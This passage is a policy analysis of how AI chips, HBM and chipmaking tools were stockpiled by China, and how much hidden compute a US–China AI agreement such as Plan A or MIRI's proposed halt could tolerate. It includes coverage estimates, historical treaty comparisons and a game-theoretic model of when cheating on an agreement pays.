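Huawei used the Taiwanese dies as a stockpile, although it got them by evading an existing ban rather than by buying ahead of a future one. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. Together, the two years' chips contain about 2 million dies. SMIC made some of these dies, but *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) attributes most of the 2025 chips to the Taiwanese stock. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out within nine months.

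### Memory from South Korea

On December 2, 2024, the United States announced controls on advanced HBM, with full compliance due on December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues. It had struggled to sell its HBM for Western AI chips, which gave it another reason to ship quickly. Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks in total, and other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. Patel and colleagues blame the US government and the press for signalling the controls months ahead.

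Epoch AI writes of "more than 10 million" stacks, but this is not an independent count. Its calculation starts from the same 13 million and assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Epoch AI then subtracts the memory in late-2024 and 2025 production:

- 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each used 1.2 million.
- 610,000 910Cs with eight stacks each used 4.9 million.
- If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei had to start with about 7.6 million stacks to finish those chips.

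That left 2.8 million stacks, enough to make 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. Smuggled memory stretched the supply, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025), CSIS had thought the stockpile would cover more than a year of production. It appears to have lasted about two years.

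The scarcer part determines how many chips such a hoard can produce:

finished 910Cs = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8) × packaging yield

At an 80 percent yield, 2.9 million dies and 13 million stacks are enough to make 1.16 million chips, or about 930,000 H100e. That is nearly nine times what China would need to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in a year.

### Nvidia chips

When the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia quickly altered its products to stay within the limits. In *DeepSeek*, written testimony to a House committee, Allen (2025) says officials understood by December that the altered chips defeated the purpose of the rule. They took until October 2023 to close the loophole. Nvidia's sales to China over those twelve months, including products other than AI chips, exceeded $9 billion.

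Nvidia then designed the H20. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American ban in April 2025 (Epoch AI). Nobody has published what share of these chips was stockpiled rather than put straight into use.

China's reaction to the end of the H20 ban was mixed evidence for the insurance motive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* predicted that if the US eased its controls, Chinese state companies and the military would hoard chips in case the controls came back. The US lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025, and the Chinese government responded by restricting imports itself. However, the prediction was about Nvidia's best chips, and the H20 is far from the best. The Chinese government may also have cared more about protecting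 Huawei's market than about building a reserve.

Parts were much cheaper to stockpile than finished chips. At $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory, 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes would cost $3.1 billion. Adding the dies brings the total to $3.6 billion, or about $3,900 per H100e before assembly costs. The H20s cost around $82,000 per H100e, although this comparison understates their value because buyers wanted them mainly for their memory.

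### Chipmaking tools

China stockpiled chipmaking tools while allied export rules were looser than American ones. The Netherlands restricted ASML's immersion DUV machines in stages and did not cover some capable models until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres call the delay a two-year window for stockpiling. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, according to SpaceWar's account of a congressional investigation. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 of the machines in 2024, for $5 billion to $7 billion.

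Shilov (2026) reports in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* that China has 343 of these tools in total, and that 270 ASML machines could make 7-nanometre chips. Many are probably already being used to make other products. Gerke reports in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that the stockpile should cover several years of expansion.

AI chip production would need very few of these machines. The Ascend 950s that Huawei plans for 2026 would take about 43,000 wafers at the illustrative yield used earlier. If each wafer needs 100 lithography passes, that is 4.3 million passes. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate each machine's theoretical maximum at 2.4 million passes a year, so four machines running at half that rate could complete them within a year.

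A fab also needs tools for etching, depositing and inspecting the layers, and Allen's industry sources said a shortage of these tools had held SMIC back. Two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools legally, telling American suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chip. They left some of the equipment unused and sold it to SMIC in a deal completed in early 2025. SMIC then expected to reach 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of the year. An inspector who checked only SMIC before the sale would not have found the unused equipment.

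Companies can start stockpiling just because they expect a rule. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to an American blacklist. As of September 2025, it was still not on the list.

### Comparing the hoards

| Hoard | How well it keeps | When it becomes obsolete | Visibility | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Probably for years without power | Operators may replace them in three to six years, but a violator can keep them | Good sales records; heavy power use once running | Servers, networking, a building |
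| Logic dies | Probably for years in dry storage | With the one chip design they fit | Tiny; the fab may know only a front company | Matching memory, packaging |
| HBM | As dies | Quickly, if new chips need different stacks | Tiny; few sellers | Matching dies, packaging |
| Chipmaking tools | For many years with servicing | Slowly, because they can print new designs | Large; few makers | A whole fab, staff, spare parts |

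Memory is easy to hide. If each stack took up four cubic centimetres with its packing, all 13 million would fit in one 12-metre shipping container, while the 1.16 million chips they helped to make would fill 145,000 eight-chip servers. But stockpiled memory also becomes outdated. Most of Samsung's stacks hold 16 gigabytes, and Huawei's 950DT needs at least 24 gigabytes in each position, so Huawei can use those stacks only in the older 910C.

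Stockpiled tools can keep producing chips long after stockpiled parts would have run out, but they are hard to hide and need specialist maintenance about every six months. Fedasiuk and Torres note that ASML often does this maintenance in China. An agreement could therefore make the tools less useful even after China has stockpiled them by stopping the service visits, though China might learn to do without them.

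### Earlier races against a treaty date

Japan hurried to finish the battleship Mutsu in October 1921, weeks before the Washington naval conference opened. The United States proposed scrapping it as an unfinished ship, and Japan refused. Under the final agreement, Japan kept Mutsu, the United States completed two battleships it had offered to scrap, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. Japan benefited from the rush, but its rivals also ended up with stronger fleets than the first proposal would have allowed.

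The Threshold Test Ban Treaty gave both sides far more time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974, but its ban on underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons began only on March 31, 1976. Both conducted larger tests in the interim. One American test in October 1975 had a yield of about 1.2 megatons, eight times the limit. Later inspections cannot remove the knowledge gained from a test, and a training run similarly leaves behind a model. Talks about a training cap could therefore cause a rush to train models as well as to buy chips.

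### Reducing the reward

The cheapest way to counter stockpiling is to preserve past sales records. Governments would order chipmakers, memory companies and toolmakers to keep their records from, for example, 2022 onwards, well before anyone agrees on a treaty. This works without the hoarder's consent if the hoarder doesn't control the seller. The main drawback is the loss of commercial secrecy. Sales records also may not identify the real buyer. TSMC's could have shown who bought 2.9 million dies on paper, but the order was not in Huawei's name. The records should include identities stored in the chips' electronics as well as serial numbers, because Allen cites a report that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

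An early freeze on transfers would have done the most to limit China's memory stockpile. If the December 2024 controls had taken effect on the day they were announced, Samsung could not have shipped the last 7 million stacks, enough for about 700,000 910Cs, or 560,000 H100e. A freeze doesn't need the buyer's consent, but the sellers' governments have to act together. Patel and colleagues say Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls on chipmaking tools six months late or not at all. In an agreement that binds both the United States and China, Taiwan and South Korea would be the most important participants, because American companies depend on them too.

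A complete freeze would be expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so each month of the freeze could delay about $80 billion in spending. A narrower freeze would allow purchases of registered chips and block only unexplained purchases, such as an order for far more memory than the buyer can package.

**A cut-off date that falls before the talks** removes the benefit of buying chips during them. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, signed in September 1987, measured most countries' cuts from their 1986 levels, so a last-minute rise in output did not increase a country's allowance. This would be harder to copy for chips. If the total number of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, about 85 percent would be newer than the cut-off after two years, and no government is likely to scrap that many.

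A more realistic option would be to make the early date a deadline for registration. Owners could keep chips made after that date only if they register them and later accept the mechanism. Both parties would have to agree to this, and it would not address stockpiles that stay hidden.

**Counting parts as well as chips** covers stockpiles like Huawei's, whose dies and memory would have been missing from a declaration limited to finished chips. Inspectors could use the formula above to convert the parts into potential H100e and add them to the state's total. They would need access to the warehouses of packaging firms and distributors, and the host government could refuse it. Suppliers' records would still give a rough count if it did.

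**An amnesty for late declarations** works only if the hoarder chooses to declare. It can help a government that inherits a secret stock or finds one in its own armed forces, but a generous amnesty rewards hoarding. In 1986 and 1987 CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, registered about 90 tonnes of ivory in Burundi, which had one known wild elephant, and almost 300 tonnes in Singapore, which had none. Most of it came from poached animals, and registration let the owners sell it legally. A chip amnesty should waive the penalty for declaring late without exempting the chips from the mechanism, and it should happen only once so that owners don't wait for the next one.

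Foreign sellers' records and transfer freezes do not cover parts that a state makes at home. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei alone could make almost a million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. If talks were under way that year, China could set aside a tenth of the dies and memory to create a reserve of about 100,000 H100e that no foreign company had a record of. To prevent this, inspectors would need access to Chinese fabs and memory plants during the talks. They would need the same early access to American plants if the United States moved production home.

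## Does coverage have to be nearly total?

An agreement that starts in early 2027 might leave about 300,000 H100e uncovered in China and 700,000 in the United States. Either stock could be enough to finish a frontier training run within a few months, but neither would change the balance between the two countries much. The coverage needed therefore depends on the agreement's purpose. It also depends on how quickly others would notice cheating and what they could do about it.

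### A worked estimate for 2027

If the world has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, the United States has about 37 million, assuming it received 78 percent of the year's new capacity. China has about 3.5 million, assuming it made 1.1 million during the year and smuggled in about as many as Epoch AI estimates for 2025. Suppose both governments promise to register their chips, put a mechanism on them and admit inspectors to their fabs. The table gives a low, middle and high assumption for each way compute could still escape these controls.

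| Route | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missed by the count | 10% of 290,000 smuggled chips, 30% of 660,000 or 60% of 1.6 million (all in H100e) | 0.1%, 0.5% or 1.5% of all chips |
| Registered chips without a working mechanism | 0.1%, 1% or 5% of all chips | 0.1%, 1% or 5% of all chips |
| Hoarded parts | 2% or 10% of a year's output without foreign memory, or a rush like Samsung's in December 2024 | 0.1%, 0.5% or 2% of a year's purchases |
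| Undeclared production over three years | 0.1%, 1% or 10% of 3 million H100e | 0.1%, 1% or 10% of 300,000 H100e |

These percentages are guesses. For registered chips, they range from 0.1 percent for vetted devices with frequent inspections to 5 percent for firmware licences with occasional inspections. The estimate for American production is low because it assumes that Taiwan admits inspectors, which leaves only domestic fabs for secret orders.

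| H100e | China, low | China, middle | China, high | US, low | US, middle | US, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the count | 30,000 | 200,000 | 960,000 | 37,000 | 185,000 | 555,000 |
| No working mechanism | 4,000 | 35,000 | 175,000 | 37,000 | 370,000 | 1.85 million |
| Hoarded parts | 10,000 | 50,000 | 560,000 | 23,000 | 115,000 | 460,000 |
| **Total at the start** | 44,000 | 285,000 | 1.7 million | 97,000 | 670,000 | 2.9 million |
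| Undeclared production by year three | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| **Total after three years** | 22,000 | 150,000 | 1 million | 41,000 | 290,000 | 1.2 million |

The last row assumes that a quarter of the original chips fail each year. The high totals are pessimistic because they would occur only if everything went wrong at once.

In China the main weakness is the chip count, because missed chips make up 70 percent of the middle total for uncovered compute. Cutting the retrofit's failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would lower the Chinese total only from 285,000 to about 254,000, but it would halve the American total, from 670,000 to 337,000. More than half of the uncovered compute in the United States is in registered data centres, whose locations inspectors know. The American total could be much higher at first, because vetted network cards would take two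 to four years to develop and install. If 5 percent of registered American chips escaped control in the meantime, the middle total would be about 2.2 million.

The estimate leaves out the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk argues that American officials cannot know how China uses that capacity unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

### Comparing the totals with what matters

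A training run of 10^27 FLOP takes 80,000 H100e for a year, and a whole project, including experiments, takes 350,000 to 830,000. At the start, China's low total is too small to complete the run within a year. Its middle total could complete it in about three and a half months but could not support a full project for a year. The American middle total is enough for both.

If algorithms improved threefold a year, after three years the same run would need only 3,000 H100e and the whole project 13,000 to 31,000. Every total in the table exceeds 3,000, and even China's low total of 22,000 might support a full project. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the run would still need 24,000 H100e, slightly more than China's low total. A halt on frontier training could therefore start with imperfect coverage, but those enforcing it would have to find more of the hidden chips every year or slow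 research on algorithms.

These totals seem less alarming when the concern is the balance of power. The United States has about 10.6 times as much compute as China by this estimate. A hidden stock of 285,000 H100e in China would reduce that ratio to 9.8, and one of 670,000 in the United States would raise it to 10.8. But if the agreement limited each side to 2 million H100e, the same hidden stocks would add 14 percent to China's capacity and 34 percent to America's.

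In every case, a violator would have enough chips to break MIRI's training limit in a year. Doing so takes only 80 H100e, and the lowest total in the table is 22,000, or 275 times as many.

### Why the same percentage means different things

One percent of the American stock is 370,000 H100e, which is more than 10 percent of the Chinese stock. A treaty that required 99 percent coverage from both countries would therefore let the United States hide more than ten times as much as China. The gap is smaller in a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, which gives the United States 75 percent of total performance and China 15 percent. Even in that dataset, 2 percent of American performance equals 10 percent of Chinese performance.

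The table shows what coverage each country would need to keep its uncovered compute below a given amount.

| Uncovered compute must stay below | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 350,000 H100e (smallest full frontier project in a year) | 90% | 99.1% |
| 80,000 H100e (one frontier run in a year) | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| 3,000 H100e (the same run after three years) | 99.91% | 99.992% |
| 80 H100e (MIRI's training limit) | 99.998% | 99.9998% |

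A fixed percentage also permits more hidden compute as the total grows. At 99 percent coverage, a country that expanded from 37 million H100e to 100 million could hide 1 million instead of 370,000. For a halt or a cap, a treaty should therefore state the tolerated amount in H100e. For a balance of power, it could set a ceiling in proportion to the smaller party's declared stock, so that the party with more chips isn't allowed to hide more.

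An equal limit on hidden chips may be hard to negotiate. If the limit were 80,000 H100e for each country, the American authorities would have to account for their country's chips about ten times as accurately as the Chinese authorities would for theirs. The US government would probably object that its companies faced more inspections than China's, even though the limit was the same for both countries.

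### Plan A and its 98.5 percent

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040*, its scenario of a US–Chinese agreement, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its proposal, Plan A, would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centres that both countries can audit. The two governments would then gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a post whose author wrote small parts of the plan, reports the project's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most chips are in sites the size of small cities, and sales records would lead inspectors to most of the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, similarly estimates that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). These estimates of what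 inspectors could achieve do not establish that an agreement would fail at 97 percent coverage.

The size of a hidden project also depends on whether the 1.5 percent is a share of China's chips or the world's. Astral Codex Ten describes it as a share of China's chips, which would give a hidden project only about 50,000 H100e. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. With 50 million H100e in the world, 1.4 percent is 700,000, or a fifth of China's stock.

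Plan A can tolerate the hidden chips because declared AI research keeps advancing. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100e. The world has some 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research, so the secret project has about 1/200 of the research compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and that the agreement should achieve its aims before then.

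A rough check suggests that this depends heavily on slow algorithmic progress. If the secret project's methods improved threefold a year, its 500,000 H100e could do after 4.8 years what the declared side's 100 million could do at the start. At 1.5-fold a year it would take 13 years, and at tenfold a little over two. The declared side would have advanced by then, so matching its starting point would not by itself be enough to win. Plan A also tries to get most of its progress from extra compute, which a secret project cannot copy, and less from new algorithms. But all research would be public under the plan, so the secret project could use any new method that works on a small cluster.

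### Why MIRI expects to tolerate some hidden chips

Scher, writing for MIRI, guesses that the equivalent of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 chips would escape inspectors. Some owners would hide chips before the agreement, and others might pool gaming cards. Scher says nobody knows the real number, but expects it to be too low to be a major concern.

Scher expects 10,000 to 500,000 of 50 million chips to go uncovered, which means coverage of 99 to 99.98 percent. That is at least as high as Plan A's figure, although MIRI wants to stop AI development and Plan A wants to manage it. The uncovered chips would still be 125 to 6,250 times as many as a violator would need to break MIRI's own training limit within a year.

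Scher accepts the gap for several reasons. Scher and colleagues set their limit well below the level they consider dangerous, so breaking it would not immediately produce superintelligence. Hidden chips would wear out, and inspectors would keep finding more. The agreement would also restrict research, which should slow the decline in the compute a violator needs. Scher guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its current rate. If that means efficiency would compound a third as fast, a threefold yearly improvement would become 1.44-fold. The 80,000 H100e needed for a frontier run would then fall to about 27,000 after three years instead of 3,000.

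The upper end of Scher's range is hard to reconcile with a strict halt. In a year, 500,000 H100e could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly twelve times the compute used to train Grok 4, and nobody knows whether a model trained with that much compute would be safe. Scher also warns that the research restrictions would be harder to verify once AI systems can do the research themselves. MIRI's case for tolerating missed chips therefore depends much more on starting early and enforcing the research ban than on the number of chips missed.

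### Aarne and Petrie's moving frontier

Aarne and Petrie's agreement would need less complete coverage because it would follow the frontier as it moves instead of holding a fixed ceiling. They think a census of existing chips could reduce unaccounted-for compute to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards. They concede that nobody could conclusively prove that a government has no secret data centre.

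On this view, 285,000 hidden H100e are manageable as long as 37 million others remain in use and their owners keep improving their models. The exception is a danger such as an engineered pandemic, where better models may not be able to undo the harm from a weaker one. Plan A is closer to Aarne and Petrie's view than to MIRI's, at least until it pauses progress in the mid-2030s. Its declared models would then stop improving while the secret project caught up, so the plan would need better coverage late in the agreement than at the start.

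### Friedman's objection to the whole approach

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that either government would keep accepting Plan A, and better coverage would not resolve that doubt. The plan gives China access to research and time to catch up, which Friedman thinks would make it unacceptable in Washington. Friedman also thinks Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a large American lead as containment. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but the state would still need a reason to keep obeying as the balance of power changes.

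Friedman also disputes the claim that Plan A works without trust, arguing that each party would have to trust the other's baseline declaration, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. According to the plan's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule, yet the scenario reaches near-total accounting in about three years. Friedman reports that the scenario's creators individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would break down or lose much of its force within a decade.

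Friedman proposes starting instead with narrow promises, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. Such an agreement needs much less coverage. If the parties agree only to test for certain dangerous capabilities at declared civilian sites, inspectors do not have to find every other chip in the country. Friedman's proposal is easier to start than Plan A, but it would not reassure a government that fears a secret military project, because it does not cover what happens outside those sites.

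### How soon others would notice

A large hidden stock of chips does more computing and also leaves less time to catch the violator. For each of China's three starting totals, the table uses the earlier illustration, in which 500 insiders each have a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year.

| Hidden compute | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Chance of a report during the run |
|---|---|---|
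| 44,000 H100e | 22 months | 99% |
| 285,000 H100e | 3.4 months | 50% |
| 1.7 million H100e | 17 days | 11% |

The real differences would probably be smaller, because a bigger project involves more people, and insiders could report it while it is still under construction. But the last few percent of coverage are worth pursuing even if perfect coverage is impossible. By this calculation, reducing a hidden stock from 285,000 H100e to 44,000 would give inspectors and informants an extra year and a half.

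Noticing that chips are missing also does not prove that a government hid them. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government lets some chips disappear and says it has lost them. Where chips need renewable licences, the parties could make an honest loss harmless by refusing to renew the licences of the missing chips. This would not help with older chips that never had a licence, which make up most of the missing chips in the estimate for China.

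Other governments also would not know how far a hidden project had got. MIRI discusses letting an international authority run a supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as a violator might have. This project could show how much time was left, but it would also create the dangerous models the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher is undecided about the idea.

### Whether others could respond in time

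Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, declared chips still work without restrictions. If China started a forbidden run on hidden chips, the United States could use a million of its own chips to reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month. If the United States cheated first, China could do the same with less than a third of its stock. Neither would gain much by cheating first if the other found out early enough.

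Rules enforced on the chip make that response slower. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that had secretly learned to bypass the rules could keep its rivals restricted by refusing to sign a change that would release them. Uncovered chips would give a cheater the same advantage. In an agreement with strong enforcement, 285,000 unrestricted H100e might be the only ones in the world able to do forbidden training. Stronger enforcement therefore makes uncovered chips more valuable to a cheater, which is an argument for pairing strict on-chip rules with especially high coverage.

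Agreements that only verify compliance have a different weakness, which is that if one collapses, both sides can immediately turn millions of chips to the work they had promised not to do. Even so, Aarne and Petrie think this kind would probably be more stable, because the first violator would find it hard to build a large lead.

Under a halt, racing to catch up with a violator would defeat the purpose. The other party has to pressure the violator or attack its chips instead, and it has to find the site first.

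### A model of when cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie set out a simple model of this choice between two equal powers. If both keep the agreement, each gets a payoff of 1. If one cheats, the agreement collapses once the other finds out, and a race begins. Three quantities decide whether cheating is worthwhile:

- W is the value of winning the race, compared with keeping the agreement.
- p is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both.
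- q is the chance that the side that cheated first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The expected value of cheating is therefore W × (1 − p) × q, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

In the main example, W is 1.5 and p is 10 percent, so cheating pays only if q is above 74 percent, because 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. The estimate of p is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. An uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than that overall figure suggests. The value of W is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put W between 2 and 10, while a state content with its current position would put it near 1.

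| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Agreement is stable if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

The inequality implies that cheating is never worthwhile if p exceeds 1 − 1/W, even for a state that is certain to win. For W = 1.5, that threshold is 33 percent. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/W, or 67 percent in this case, but that looks like a slip because it does not follow from their formula.

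In the model, uncovered compute affects the agreement's stability by changing q. If others detect cheating at once, q stays near 50 percent and cheating is worth 0.68 in the main example. If a hidden stock gives the cheater enough of a lead to raise q to 80 percent, cheating is worth 1.08 and the agreement is no longer stable. The model has no formula for converting a number of chips into q, so it cannot show whether 98.5 percent coverage is enough. It does show that an agreement can survive some cheating capacity, and that a government's ambitions may matter more than its hidden chips. With W at 5 and p at 10 percent, even perfect coverage would not keep q low enough for the agreement to be stable.

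The two countries are also far from equal. If the United States had an 80 percent chance of winning a race and W were 1.5, it would join the agreement only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 percent. Otherwise China would have to offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the United States.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several simplifications. The model assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, though most governments would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed. Correcting this would make cheating more attractive, especially when p is low. The model also treats cheating as all or nothing, when a state might begin by refusing one inspection or testing ways to break a device. Nor does it allow a state that is sure of winning to slow down and take fewer risks. They think the main relationships would hold in a more realistic version.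 That seems plausible, but negotiators should not rely much on the exact threshold of 74 percent.

### Deterrence as a supplement to hardware

Adding punishment to the model shows how it could make up for missing coverage. Suppose q is 90 percent, so that cheating is worth 1.22 in the main example, and that the other side might catch the project early and punish the violator severely enough to reduce its payoff to 0. If the chance of this is above about 18 percent, complying is better than cheating. But if the violator only has to close the site and return to the agreement, its payoff is 1, the same as for complying, so inspections alone do not deter it, even if they are likely to succeed.

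MIRI relies heavily on punishment. Scher expects that leaders who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone would take extreme measures to stop it. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but would be willing to destroy another country's AI infrastructure even at the risk of military retaliation. If inspections did not reassure them, they would spend billions on better ones or demand more intrusive access. Scher calls this "verification at gunpoint". This approach depends on governments coming to share MIRI's view of the danger, because otherwise their threats against a nuclear-armed state would not be credible.

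Threats to destroy compute also work best against chips whose locations are known. Plan A would have each side keep its data centres where the other could destroy them. Friedman argues that this could encourage a first strike, a seizure or a mistaken attack during a false alarm. Hidden chips add to the danger, because if both sides destroyed each other's declared data centres, a state with 285,000 H100e in secret sites could end up with the largest working stock in the world. Such threats are therefore safest when coverage is already high, so they cannot fully replace the search for hidden chips.

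A milder response may be more believable. Aarne and Petrie suggest that after a small violation, the offender could rebuild trust by accepting more transparency and more intrusive inspections for a time. The other party still wouldn't know whether the site it found was the only one.

### How much doubt governments accepted in the nuclear test-ban talks

Nuclear negotiators argued for decades about how much cheating they could tolerate. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts designed a network of about 180 monitoring posts to identify explosions as small as roughly 5 kilotons. New American data soon showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Scientists also calculated that a state could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cavity.

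The United States therefore wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Seismologists could help estimate how many tests each number might catch, but the governments had to decide how much risk of a missed test was acceptable. They avoided that decision by leaving underground tests legal. Their treaty of August 1963 banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Both countries went on to conduct hundreds of tests underground.

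The argument continued even after instruments improved. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provided for more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because very small tests might escape detection. In 2002 a US National Academy of Sciences panel judged that the worst case without a treaty would be far more dangerous for the United States than the worst case of secret testing under the treaty. The senators and the panel disagreed more about what to compare the remaining risk with than about what the instruments could detect.

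In 1988, the American arms-control negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. For AI chips, this standard might allow 100,000 or more hidden H100e in an agreement about the balance of power, but only a few thousand in a halt that had already lasted three years.

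The parties to an AI agreement could also follow the 1963 compromise and ban only what they can verify. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would leave smaller runs legal, but a violator would need tens of thousands of chips, instead of 80, to break it within a year. But one secret training run produces a finished model that the state can copy and use, while one secret nuclear test gives an experienced nuclear power only a little more knowledge. A government that thinks a single such model could be catastrophic has good reason to demand more certainty than the Senate did in 1963.
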